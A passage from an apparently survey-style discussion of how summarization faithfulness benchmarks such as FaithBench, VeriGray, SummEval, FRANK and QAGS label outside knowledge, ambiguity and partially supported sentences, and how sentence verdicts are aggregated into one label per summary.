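Suppose the reporter in the Ebola example mistakenly wrote that the FDA approved the vaccine in 2017, and the summary gives the year as 2019 without noting the correction. The summary's statement is true, but it contradicts the source rather than just adding to it.

Rashkin and colleagues gave the clearest guidelines on this case, telling annotators to ignore whether the article is correct or trustworthy because that is a matter for a separate evaluation. Under these guidelines, the corrected year fails. In the second round of the study by Maynez and colleagues, a summary that contradicted its article counted as not factual, so the correct year would have counted as false. Under Cao and colleagues' procedure, the result could depend on the annotator. One who found that the article didn't support 2019 and then looked it up would label it a true addition,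 while one who saw it as a distortion of the article would put it in the category that Cao and colleagues excluded from their experiments.

The best argument for allowing corrections is that most readers of a news summary want to know when the approval happened, even if the article gives the wrong date. But the model may be the one that is wrong. If an article reports a recent change, a model with older training data could replace it with outdated information. A silent correction also hides the disagreement, so the reader has no reason to check either date.

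Some systems are designed to weigh their own knowledge against a text. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) describes a method for answering questions from retrieved documents. The model looks for conflicts between individual facts and rejects passages that introduce logical inconsistencies. A summariser that worked this way might depart from its source by design.

An open correction would serve readers better, such as "The article dates the approval to 2017, but it took place in 2019." Only the first half of that sentence passes the "according to" test. Under the minimum rule, this summary therefore gets the same score as one that changes the year without noting the change, and a lower score than one that repeats the mistake.

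### How guidelines word the rule

Newer instructions are no clearer than older ones about outside knowledge. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) uses error types, including "Out of Article Error", from FRANK, a benchmark of news summaries. Zhang and colleagues wrote their 2026 instructions for a language model instead of human annotators, but the same question arises about true statements that are absent from the source.

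| Guidelines | Wording of the rule | True statements from outside the source |
|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues, whole summaries | An error is "not directly stated, heavily implied, or logically entailed" | Incorrect, with the apple example |
| Krishna and colleagues, clauses | Information that is "not present" gets a no | Not mentioned |
| Rashkin and colleagues | The summary must be accurate after "according to the news article" | Not discussed in general, but rejected in the rugby example |
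| *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* | An error is "information not present in the source article" | Not mentioned |
| Zhang and colleagues | Every claim must be "directly supported by, or trivially entailed by" the source | Not mentioned |

Read literally, all five rule out the statement about apples. But only the people who rated whole summaries for Krishna and colleagues were explicitly warned that being true does not make a statement faithful. The annotators who judged the same summaries clause by clause had to infer this from the words "not present". The missing warning probably mattered little for the science fiction stories, because their events exist only in the text. It could have mattered more for the PubMed articles, because annotators with experience of biomedical research might recognise a statement as true even if it was absent from the article.

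The guidelines differ more on inferences. George Harrison's age follows logically from the two dates, so it passes under Krishna and colleagues' definition for whole summaries. The calculation may not be "trivial" enough for Zhang and colleagues, who also reject "unsupported inferences" and doubtful cases. An annotator who took "not present" literally would reject the age, because the number 25 appears in the passage only as the day of Harrison's birth. Rashkin and colleagues quote an even narrower instruction from an earlier study, under which a sentence is unfaithful if its information is "not expressed in the source".

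None of these guidelines defines the background knowledge that an annotator may use to connect a source with a summary. Rashkin and colleagues came closest. After collecting their data, they had to set standards for whether a surname is enough to identify a person and when a place name can stand alone. They also concluded that annotators inevitably draw on their own world knowledge as texts become more complex, and that some disagreement among annotators is legitimate.

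## Labels between "supported" and "unsupported"

An annotator who can only answer yes or no must give Juncker's correct title the same label as either a sentence copied from the article or an invented quotation. Some researchers have therefore added labels for statements that are neither clearly supported nor clearly wrong.

### Outside knowledge as a separate label

In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) had two experienced annotators mark spans in 600 news summaries by BART and PEGASUS. Like Maynez and colleagues, the annotators treated distortions of the article as intrinsic errors. They checked material that wasn't in the article against Wikipedia, and labelled it "world knowledge" if Wikipedia confirmed it and an extrinsic error otherwise.

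One BART summary mentions "Manchester United captain Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City". The annotators labelled "Wayne" as world knowledge and "Manchester City" as an error. BART gave the start of "Wayne" a probability of 92% and the start of "Manchester City" only 10%. World knowledge often had higher probabilities than extrinsic errors in other summaries, and Cao and Wang argue that researchers should evaluate the two separately. The probabilities may help a program distinguish world knowledge from errors, but they don't show whether readers want either kind of addition.

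The annotators' kappa was 0.35 on XSum and 0.45 on CNN/DM, although they discussed their disagreements after every 50 summaries. Those figures cover all the labels together, so world knowledge may not have been the main difficulty. Using Wikipedia as the test also means that a true detail about an obscure player could count as an error because Wikipedia doesn't mention it.

### Benign and questionable additions

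*FaithBench* has two middle labels. It consists of 75 short passages, each summarized by ten models from eight families. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are all now dated. To find hard cases, the researchers ran five automatic checkers on existing summaries and shortlisted passages for which the checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. They then removed noisy passages and some that required knowledge of European sports. Error rates on this material are therefore higher than on ordinary documents.

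Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked suspect spans. They labelled a span "benign" if it was clearly a hallucination but knowledge, common sense or reasoning supported it well enough for a reader to find it "acceptable or welcomed". They used "questionable" if people would disagree about whether it was a hallucination at all, and "unwanted" for other hallucinations. Their instructions included these examples:

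| Label | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Questionable | A train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | It was almost 3 hours late |
| Benign | President Biden visited Japan | Joe Biden was in Japan |
| Benign | 23% of a university's students are minorities, and international students come from 90 nations | The university has a diverse student body |
| Unwanted | People believed that the Earth was flat | The Earth was flat |

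Of the two benign examples, Biden's first name comes from outside the source, while the statement about diversity is an inference from the source's own figures. The second might count as faithful under Krishna and colleagues' definition, which accepts anything the source "heavily" implies. The definition of "benign" also depends on what readers find acceptable, which may differ between a newspaper reader and a lawyer.

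At least two annotators judged each summary, and most summaries had three. They first worked independently, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was sometimes as low as 0. They then discussed their disagreements but didn't have to reach a consensus. To calculate the final agreement, the researchers reduced each annotator's marks on a summary to the most severe label. From least to most severe, the labels were consistent, benign, questionable and unwanted.

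| Categories compared | Alpha after discussion |
|---|---|
| Consistent, unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent, benign, unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | 0.582 |

The researchers take the lower figures as evidence that borderline cases are subjective and that the benchmark needs labels for them. They also acknowledge low agreement on both middle labels and the need for a better taxonomy. A "questionable" label would be more useful if annotators agreed on when to apply it. If one annotator calls a statement consistent, another calls it unwanted and a third calls it questionable, alpha counts all three as disagreeing with each other, even though the third correctly predicted that people would disagree.

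Counting the middle labels differently also changes how models compare. The table gives the share of summaries that count as hallucinated under each of three rules.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 53% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 53% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 61% | 83% |
| Command-R | 68% | 84% | 92% |

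Claude 3.5 Sonnet shares third place among the ten models if only unwanted hallucinations count, but comes seventh if benign ones count too. The worst label was "benign" for 21% of its summaries. Someone's willingness to use this model may therefore depend on whether they welcome helpful background from outside the source.

Later users of the data haven't always kept the middle labels. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested automatic checkers only on consistent and unwanted summaries because they considered the others too ambiguous. They also replaced the harshest annotator's label with the most severe label that a majority supported. The published figures imply these counts:

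| Whose label counts | Consistent | Benign | Questionable | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harshest annotator's | 175 | 74 | 77 | 424 |
| A majority's | 203 | 84 | 67 | 396 |

Tamber and colleagues left out summaries with the middle labels, "benign" and "questionable", which removed 151 of the 750 summaries, or one in five, from their test. In the original test, the researchers had grouped benign summaries with consistent ones and questionable summaries with unwanted ones. If a checker rejects a summary for adding the first name in "Joe Biden", a case that Tamber and colleagues' test excludes, it would be wrong in the original test but right under the strict rule of checking only against the source.

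They also asked a language model to sort the summaries into consistent, benign and unwanted, after showing it the human labels on nine other summaries of the same passage. It recognised only 10 of the 84 benign summaries, calling 51 of the others consistent and 23 unwanted. So even with labelled examples from the same passage, the model didn't learn what annotators meant by "benign".

### Classes based on what the source implies

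In October 2025, Ding and colleagues published VeriGray, a benchmark meant to replace these labels with precise definitions. They reused documents and summaries from *FaithBench*, discarded the labels, and added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Their annotators judged one sentence at a time. The definitions lead to four questions:

1. Does the sentence state any fact? If not, as with "would you like to learn more?", it belongs to the no-fact class.
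2. Does the document imply the sentence? If so, it is explicitly supported when the document contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in it, and implicitly supported otherwise.
3. Does the document imply that the sentence is false? If so, it is contradicting.
4. Do the document and outside knowledge together imply the sentence? If so, it is out-dependent, and the annotator must cite a reliable web page. If not, it is fabricated.

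Some sentences have more than one plausible reading. If the readings lead to different classes, the sentence is ambiguous.

In the formal definitions, D is the document, E is outside knowledge about the world, E ∪ D is both combined, and s is the sentence. D ⊨ s means D logically implies s, D ⊭ s means it doesn't, and ¬s means s is false.

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, with an equivalent in D for everything in s | The summary repeats that investigators opened a jet's "black box" in Moscow on a Friday |
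| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, without such an equivalent | A city wins a championship without bidding, as Osaka did for 2007, and the summary adds that this is not the first time |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | The fighter José Aldo is making his eighth title defence, but the summary credits it to his opponent |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and E ∪ D ⊭ s | Five holes-in-one in a day equal a record, but the summary says one golfer equalled it with his two |
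| Out-dependent | D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s | An article mentions golf's green jacket, and the summary mentions the Masters Tournament |
| Ambiguous | Different readings lead to different classes | A factory was "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", where the year could date the protests or the move |

The out-dependent example comes from an article reporting that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and received his sixth in 1986. The summary says that he has won the Masters Tournament six times. The article never connects the jacket with winning the Masters, so a reader has to know that the winner receives one. Annotators who follow golf might call the sentence supported without noticing that they had used outside knowledge, while others might reject it. Under Ding and colleagues' scheme, both groups should label it out-dependent and cite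 a page about the club that hosts the tournament.

This is better than asking what an ordinary reader would accept, because two people who disagree about whether the sentence is acceptable can still agree on why it is doubtful. But the class also includes statements that outside knowledge can establish without the source, such as "apples contain vitamin C." The statement about Nicklaus requires both outside knowledge and the article.

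"Fabricated" is similarly broad. If the Ebola article doesn't name the vaccine's manufacturer, a summary that names the wrong company is fabricated. A summary that includes an FDA official's private remark, which nobody can confirm or refute, is also fabricated. A developer might want to treat a known falsehood differently from an unverifiable statement, but the class doesn't distinguish them.

Under this scheme, annotators no longer have to decide how much an ordinary reader knows, but they do have to separate knowledge of the world from knowledge of language, because Ding and colleagues exclude vocabulary, grammar and ordinary usage from E. To a golf writer, "won a green jacket" may mean "won the Masters", which would make the link a matter of vocabulary and the sentence supported.

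### How much depends on the unsure sentences

The annotators labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries.

| Group | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Supported | 74% (61% explicitly, 13% implicitly) |
| Unfaithful | About 15% (12% fabricated, the rest contradicting) |
| Out-dependent | 9% |
| Ambiguous | Under 1% |

Most of the rest had no factual content. The number of out-dependent sentences was more than half the number of unfaithful ones, so any overall error rate depends heavily on how the out-dependent sentences are counted.

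The effect was greatest for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the two models with the largest share of unsure sentences (out-dependent or ambiguous). About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful and another 16% were unsure, so counting unsure sentences as errors raises its rate of problem sentences from about 6% to about 22%. The summaries in the dataset average five sentences. If problems occurred independently, 27% of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one at the lower rate and 71% at the higher rate. Independence is a reasonable approximation because Ding and colleagues found little sign that one unfaithful sentence makes the next more likely.

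Counting unsure sentences along with unfaithful ones doesn't necessarily change which model looks better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fewest unfaithful sentences (3%), and no model had more than 16% unsure sentences, so its combined rate is at most about 19%, still below GPT-5's. But a model with 10% unfaithful and 5% unsure sentences would look worse than GPT-5 if only unfaithful sentences were counted, and better if both were. The measured rates probably overstate how often the models make such mistakes in everyday use, because researchers selected documents on which automatic checkers disagreed.

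### Who checked the labels

Before starting, the two annotators studied examples and passed a quiz on difficult cases. For each sentence, they recorded intermediate answers, such as whether the document supported it, and the software rejected any label that didn't match those answers. These checks and the second annotator's review of each label catch careless mistakes. But Ding and colleagues don't report how often the two annotators chose the same class before seeing each other's work, which is needed to test their main claim that strict definitions reduce ambiguity in annotation. *FaithBench* does report agreement between annotators, though it is low.

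The five language models that helped to find annotators' mistakes didn't check sentences labelled with the new classes, out-dependent and ambiguous. A model could flag the green-jacket sentence if an annotator wrongly labelled it supported, but no model would flag a supported sentence wrongly labelled out-dependent.

GPT-5 was one of the five models. It had also written some of the summaries, and Ding and colleagues later tested it as an automatic checker. Their most accurate checker was GPT-5 with access to the web pages that the annotators had saved as evidence. It may well be the best, but it had an advantage because people had reconsidered the test's labels partly in response to its objections. In the acknowledgements, the team also thanks a colleague for correcting dozens of annotation errors that the first checks had missed.

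Ding and colleagues labelled some sentences differently from *FaithBench*'s annotators. In one example, a summary calls a list of nominees the 2014 Booker Prize shortlist, but the passage identifies the year only as the prize's 46th. The earlier annotators all considered the sentence consistent. Calling it out-dependent is more accurate, because readers need outside knowledge to work out the year.

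Another of their corrections is less convincing. The source reports Turkey's claim that a Russian jet ignored warnings "to leave its airspace", and the summary changes this to Syrian airspace. The earlier annotators unanimously called the change unwanted. Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous because of the word "its", but Turkey is the only country the sentence has mentioned. Annotators still have to judge which readings are plausible without help from the definitions.

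They also departed from strict implication for quotations. If the speaker was clearly identified, they allowed a summary to state the content of the quotation as fact. For example, if an article quotes a named minister as saying that crime has halved, a summary stating that crime has halved would pass, even though the article implies only that the minister said so. This rule could hide serious errors in news summaries, where much of the content is what people said.

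### When the source is wrong about the world

Ding and colleagues assume that the document and outside knowledge never contradict each other. They removed documents that contradicted themselves, but an article can be consistent and still contain a mistake, like the imaginary report that dates the Ebola vaccine's approval to 2017.

Suppose the summary gives the correct year, 2019. The document implies that 2019 is wrong, so the sentence counts as contradicting. But the document and outside knowledge contradict each other, and in standard logic, contradictory premises imply every statement. Together they also imply the sentence about 2019, so it counts as out-dependent too. For the same reason, no sentence in a summary of this article could count as fabricated, including one that reports an approval by the Vatican.

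The case about 2019 is a real problem, although no annotator would accept that last conclusion. An annotator who first looks for contradictions would label the sentence contradicting, while one who first searches the web could label it out-dependent and cite a reliable page. A rule that the source takes priority would solve this. *FaithBench* includes such a rule in its instructions, which state that a faithful summary may contradict real-world facts as long as the source does too.

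### Ambiguity in the wording

Even if everyone agrees on what an annotator may know, a sentence can still have two meanings. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls a summary ambiguous if it has several correct interpretations in the context of the document and these lead to opposite verdicts on faithfulness. A sentence with two meanings that are both supported is not ambiguous by this definition.

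In one of their examples, Angela Merkel says that Europe can no longer fully depend on others "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The phrase could mean that she spoke after Brexit and after Trump's comments on climate change, which fits the source, or that Trump commented on both subjects, which the source doesn't report.

Professional linguists examined 770 sentences from summaries of meetings. They chose from 16 types of ambiguity, most of which fall into three groups: hidden reasoning, unclear meaning, and missing or confused context. Two experts then reviewed their answers and made the final decisions, classifying 131 sentences (17%) as ambiguous. Agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous (kappa) was about 0.40 before the experts' review and 0.73 after it. The first figure, which is only moderate, better reflects how consistently people recognise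 ambiguity on their own.

Ambiguous sentences made up 17% of this dataset and under 1% of VeriGray. Summaries of meetings may be vaguer than summaries of news articles, but the two datasets also define ambiguity differently. For example, a source announces that the Bloomington Street Festival will be held on 2 and 3 February, and a summary states that some streets will be closed on those days. Koupaee and colleagues count the summary sentence as ambiguous because the closure is a deduction and isn't stated in the source, even though the sentence has only one meaning. Under Ding and colleagues' scheme, the sentence would be implicitly supported if a street festival necessarily closes streets, and otherwise it would depend on outside knowledge about such events.

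Only 29% of the ambiguous meeting sentences had unclear meaning, or about 5% of all the sentences. Even these include sentences that are vague or too general, as well as sentences with two distinct readings. The 17% figure is therefore closer to the share of sentences that are hard to judge than to the share that are ambiguous in the usual sense.

When Koupaee and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences, automatic checkers agreed better with the human labels. Removing hard sentences would improve agreement even if each had only one valid answer, so this isn't strong evidence that the removed labels were arbitrary. The researchers also tried to detect ambiguity by asking a language model for a verdict 41 times and looking for nearly even splits. This had a balanced accuracy of 52%, barely better than guessing, so a model can evidently give the same verdict repeatedly on a sentence that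 supports two. Having models argue opposite sides and then assessing whether both had sound arguments worked better, at 71%.

### Telling ambiguity from mistakes

If two annotators disagree, the sentence may be ambiguous, or one of them may be wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these cases in 1,749 statements from 14 existing benchmarks, including news summaries, RAGTruth and WiCE. They had four language models judge every statement. If a model disagreed with the original human label, they used other prompts to assess whether its reasoning was complete and sound. This left 344 statements for people to inspect.

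Two of the researchers read the model's reasoning for each statement and judged whether it was correct and whether any point in it was debatable. If neither found anything debatable, they considered the original label wrong when both judged the reasoning correct, and the model wrong when both judged it incorrect. After a further round to catch their own mistakes, they treated the remaining statements as ambiguous.

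| Verdict | Statements | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Original label wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

In the first round, the two researchers agreed on only 52.4% of the statements they inspected, even though they had seen the same argument from a model before answering. Independent readers might have agreed even less.

Missing or indirect information in the document caused 38% of the ambiguous cases, and unclear language caused 30%. Another 20% depended on outside knowledge. In one article about football, a model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as names for Manchester United, but an annotator who didn't follow the sport might not. A further 10% were about numerical precision, such as whether "1000.3" can fairly be reported as "1000". Ding and colleagues have no class for rounding, so an annotator would have to decide whether the exact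 figure implies the rounded one.

Seo and colleagues warn that the combined 16% of ambiguous and mislabelled statements doesn't apply to the full benchmarks, because they had already filtered out many statements that couldn't be verified and balanced the number of supported and unsupported ones. Their procedure also misses any error that the original annotators and all four models shared.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous statements changed the ranking of nine automatic checkers. MiniCheck, a small model trained for the task, fell from second to fifth, behind larger general-purpose models. But reviewers saw a statement only if a general-purpose model had disagreed with its label, so every correction favoured such a model, as in the relabelling by Nahum and colleagues. The four models that helped find the errors weren't in the ranking, but others like them would probably make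 similar judgements and so benefit. The new labels may be better, but the change in ranking isn't independent evidence that MiniCheck is worse.

Worked examples greatly changed how two models labelled the 32 statements that depended on outside knowledge. With only general instructions, OpenAI's o3-mini labelled 26 of them supported. With nine worked examples added, it labelled 14 supported. OpenAI's o1 went from 27 to 17. The statements and documents were the same both times. Examples could shift people's judgements too, and guidelines rarely include an example of an addition that is true but not in the source.

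### Steps on a scale or different kinds of problem

Ding and colleagues also rank their classes from least to most faithful: contradicting, fabricated, ambiguous, no-fact, out-dependent, implicitly supported, and explicitly supported.

Part of this order works well as a measure of confidence. When GPT-5, given the saved web pages, labelled a sentence explicitly supported, the sentence was unfaithful less than 4% of the time. More than 60% of all sentences received this label. The risk rose when implicitly supported and out-dependent sentences also counted as safe. An editor could therefore check the explicitly supported sentences lightly and spend more time on the others.

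The order makes less sense as a scale of faithfulness. Explicitly and implicitly supported sentences both follow from the document, so they differ in how easy they are to check, not in how faithful they are. A question such as "would you like to learn more?" has no degree of faithfulness, but it ranks above an ambiguous sentence and below the sentence about the green jacket. An ambiguous sentence gets the same rank whether its less favourable reading contradicts the source or only adds to it. Fabricated sentences rank above contradicting ones, but an invented drug dose could do more harm than a contradiction about the date of a press conference.

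*FaithBench* also mixes two properties in the order of its labels: whether a statement is a hallucination and how much harm it does. A benign statement is certainly a hallucination but does little harm, while a questionable one may not be a hallucination. Ranking benign above questionable makes sense for someone worried about misleading readers, but someone who cares only about whether the source supports a statement might reverse them.

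Ding and colleagues use their ordering of the classes to score automatic checkers. They first reduce each checker's answers to "faithful" or "unfaithful". Then they take every pair of sentences from different classes and count an error if the checker ranks the less faithful sentence higher, or half an error if it ranks both the same. Having only two possible answers creates many ties, so with the published class sizes, a checker that put every sentence in the right class would still get an error score of about 17%. The best checker scored 31.9%, and random guessing would score 50%.

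Treating the classes as steps on a scale can also lead people to give the middle ones half credit, as the TREC organisers did for partial support. GPT-5's rate of problem sentences would then be 14%, halfway between the 6% for a reader who accepts outside knowledge and the 22% for one who rejects it, so it would be right for neither. Half credit would also count the sentence about Nicklaus's six Masters wins as half faithful, though nothing in it is wrong.

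When a long sentence is only partly supported, one clause can be right and another wrong, and splitting the sentence separates them. Splitting doesn't help with the green jacket example, because the doubt there is about which knowledge an annotator may use, however short the statement is. If annotators recorded separate answers, such as "not implied by the article alone" and "implied once the reader knows about the jacket", a lawyer and a sports editor could apply different rules to the same annotations.

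## One yes-or-no label for a whole summary

Researchers who test automatic checkers usually use benchmarks that give each summary a single label, "consistent" (faithful) or "inconsistent", rather than annotators' full answers. In many cases, the benchmark's compilers computed this label from annotators' ratings, sentence verdicts or marked spans, so whether a summary is labelled "consistent" can depend on the rule they used.

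### How benchmarks compute the label

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had three experts and five crowdworkers rate 16 models' summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles on four qualities, each from 1 to 5. One quality was consistency, which requires that a summary "contains only statements that are entailed by the source document". The experts' average scores had almost no correlation with the crowdworkers'. For example, one accurate but clumsy summary repeated "camera" three times. The experts gave it a 5 for consistency, while the crowdworkers gave it an average of 3.2.

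The experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.41 at first. It rose to 0.71 after they rechecked scores that differed by more than two points, this time seeing the other experts' scores.

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) and *TRUE* (2022) describe the same rule for turning these ratings into labels. A summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5, so ratings of 5, 5 and 4 produce the same label as three 1s. The second round did little to settle such cases because the experts rechecked only large differences.

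The two benchmarks also get different results from this rule, with 81.6% of the SummEval summaries consistent in *TRUE* and 90.6% in SummaC. SummaC has 1,700 summaries and *TRUE* has 1,600, but even if the extra 100 were all consistent, the share would rise only to about 83%, so the two teams must have used different ratings or applied the rule differently.

For QAGS, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, had three crowdworkers give a yes-or-no judgement on each sentence of 474 news summaries. They took the majority verdict on each sentence and averaged the verdicts across the summary (the mean rule). *TRUE* instead used the minimum rule, which labels a summary consistent only if every sentence passes. Under that rule, 48% of the CNN/DM summaries in QAGS are consistent. Workers were told to reject ungrammatical sentences,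 so under the minimum rule one badly written sentence can get an accurate summary labelled "inconsistent".

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) also collected three verdicts on each sentence, for 2,250 news summaries. In a pilot, graded ratings of whole summaries had produced lower agreement. *TRUE* counts a summary as consistent only if every sentence passes a majority vote. Laban and colleagues instead count it as consistent if most annotators found no error anywhere in it.

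For other datasets, researchers had to decide what counts as an error. Polytope's annotators marked problems such as omissions and duplications along with inaccuracies, and only 6.6% of its summaries are labelled consistent in SummaC. When Tang, Goyal and colleagues built AggreFact from nine existing datasets (*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, 2022), they stopped counting additions, omissions and duplications as errors because they judged them unrelated to consistency.

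### One summary under several rules

Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate their error types with a short article about vaccines. It reports that the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak, and that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started. It doesn't name the country where the trials are running. Suppose a model summarises the article in three sentences, and three annotators, A, B and C, check them.

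| Summary sentence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The vaccine took five years to develop. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started in China. | Yes | No | Yes |

C notices that the five years are the time since the outbreak, not the time spent on development. B notices that the article doesn't mention China. Both are right, and A misses both errors. Suppose also that A would rate the summary 5 on a five-point scale, while B and C would each rate it 4.

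| Rule | Where benchmarks use it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every expert must give a 5 | SummEval | Inconsistent |
| Most annotators must find no error in the summary | FRANK in SummaC | Inconsistent |
| Every sentence must win a majority vote | FRANK and QAGS in *TRUE* | Consistent |
| Average of the majority verdicts | QAGS originally | 1.0 |

Annotators found both of the summary's errors, but no two of them found the same one, so the summary passes with a perfect score under the last two rules. If C had also rejected the sentence about China, every rule would have given "inconsistent", and the average would have been 0.67.

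The two FRANK rules may rarely produce different labels. Both benchmarks report that 33.2% of their FRANK summaries are consistent, although *TRUE* uses only 671 FRANK summaries.

The sentence about China is also partly correct, since trials have started. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets with one binary label per item. According to Zhang and colleagues, partial support counts as "unsupported" in this collection, so the sentence would get the same label even if no trials had started. This affects many items in WiCE, where over half of the full sentences were only partially supported.

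The same summary can also have different labels in different datasets. Tang and colleagues found 100 such summaries while removing duplicates from AggreFact. Of these, 98 were in both FRANK and the data from Maynez and colleagues. Tang and colleagues decided the labels for all 100 themselves.

*TRUE* defends binary labels as easy to standardise and useful for filtering out unfaithful text. It also argues that models were still at an early stage, and that machine translation adopted finer error labels only after years of progress. This second argument is weaker now because summarisers have improved much since 2022.

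### Testing whether the labels are strict

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang and colleagues ask whether human labels follow the minimum rule, as benchmarks assume, or whether people accept a summary when most of its sentences are right.

The researchers gave five small open language models (three sizes of Qwen3, one Llama 3.1 model and one OLMo 3 model) the source document and one summary sentence at a time. Each model answered 1 for faithful or 0 for unfaithful. For each summary, the researchers took the minimum and the mean of these answers, then calculated how strongly each correlated with the benchmark's label. If annotators are strict enough to reject a summary for one unfaithful sentence, the minimum should correlate more strongly.

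Suppose a summary has three sentences, and the source supports each with an independent probability of 0.9. A strict rater accepts the summary only if the source supports all three, which happens 73% of the time. If the language model judging the sentences makes no mistakes, its minimum sentence score always equals the rater's label, so the correlation between them is 1.

The mean is also 1 for the accepted summaries, but for the rejected ones it can be 0.67, 0.33 or 0. Its correlation r with the label is therefore lower. For M sentences, each supported with probability p,

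r² = M × pᴹ⁻¹ / (1 + p + … + pᴹ⁻¹)

With three sentences and p = 0.9, this gives 2.43 / 2.71, or about 0.90, so r is about 0.95. The same assumptions give these results for other raters and judges:

| Rater | Judge | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only if all three sentences are supported | Perfect | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Accepts if at least two are supported | Perfect | 0.28 | 0.57 |
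| Accepts only if all three are supported | Wrong on 10% of sentences | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The main danger, shown in the last row, is that judge errors harm the minimum more than the mean, because a single wrong 0 changes the minimum from 1 to 0. In this example, once the judge is wrong on about 9% of sentences, the mean fits a perfectly strict rater at least as well as the minimum does.

The theorem therefore requires the judge's error rate to be below a threshold that depends on how many sentences the summaries have and how often those sentences are supported. If the error rate is below that threshold and the mean still fits at least as well as the minimum, the rater cannot be applying the strict rule.

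### The correlations

| Benchmark | Texts | Judges for which the mean fits better | Largest advantage for the mean | Largest advantage for the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 0.11 | None |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 0.12 | None |

AggreFact-CNN contains news summaries, and AggreFact-Other consists of items from the rest of LLM-AggreFact. DiverSumm covers longer documents, such as research papers, government reports and meetings.

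Zhang and colleagues conclude that human labels show "Averaging Bias", meaning that the labels correlate more strongly with a summary's mean score than with its minimum. This held for every judge on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval. On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the result depended on the judge, and the differences on AggreFact-CNN were tiny. The mean's largest advantage on DiverSumm was with OLMo, whose minimum had a correlation of only 0.15 with the labels. With Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge overall, the mean was ahead by less than 0.01 on DiverSumm.

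The researchers argue that small differences don't rule out a large bias. They simulated labels in which some raters accept a summary if at least half of its sentences are supported, while the rest are strict. With a perfect judge, the mean's correlation was only 0.03 higher on AggreFact-CNN, even when 60% of the labels came from the forgiving raters. On DiverSumm, the two correlations were equal when 40% of the labels came from those raters. This is a good reason not to treat the labels as strict, but it also means that the test can't show how common forgiving raters are.

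To estimate the judges' error rates, one annotator labelled every sentence in 25 summaries from each benchmark. On AggreFact-CNN, the judges were wrong on 12% to 16% of sentences, below the threshold of 17.5%. Zhang and colleagues write that the confidence intervals also lie below the threshold, but their table gives upper limits between 22% and 26%. The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how often sentences are supported, and they estimated that from the same 82 usable sentences. Judge errors alone could therefore explain why the mean sometimes fits better on this benchmark.

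DiverSumm and HaluEval don't have this problem. Given their sentence counts and error rates, and under the theorem's assumptions, the minimum should fit a strict rater better even if the judge is wrong almost half the time.

### Where the labels came from

HaluEval pairs 10,000 reference summaries from CNN/DM, all labelled faithful, with 10,000 summaries that ChatGPT wrote to include errors. Annotators didn't supply these labels, so we can't learn anything about annotators from the uniform result on this benchmark.

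The mean can fit such labels better because the reference summaries often contain text that isn't in the article. Fabbri and colleagues found links and teasers for other stories in them, and their experts gave the references an average of 4.47 for consistency, compared with 4.98 for summaries that copied the article's first three sentences. If a reference has three supported sentences followed by "click here for the latest Manchester United news", its lowest sentence score is 0 and its mean is 0.75. HaluEval labels it faithful, so the mean is closer to the label, even though no one decided to overlook the unsupported sentence.

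AggreFact-Other is also a poor test. More than half of its items come from ExpertQA, a dataset of AI answers to experts' questions, and most of the rest come from RAGTruth. Annotators in LLM-AggreFact's datasets mostly judged single sentences or claims. Zhang and colleagues kept only items with at least two sentences, and so selected texts that their software had split into pieces. Of the 61 pieces the annotator examined, 54% were fragments or too unclear to judge.

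After the annotator set those pieces aside, only 4% of the sampled texts contained both supported and unsupported sentences. Only these texts can show whether a rater averages across sentences. In the others, all the usable sentences have the same label, so a strict rater and a forgiving one would give the same answer.

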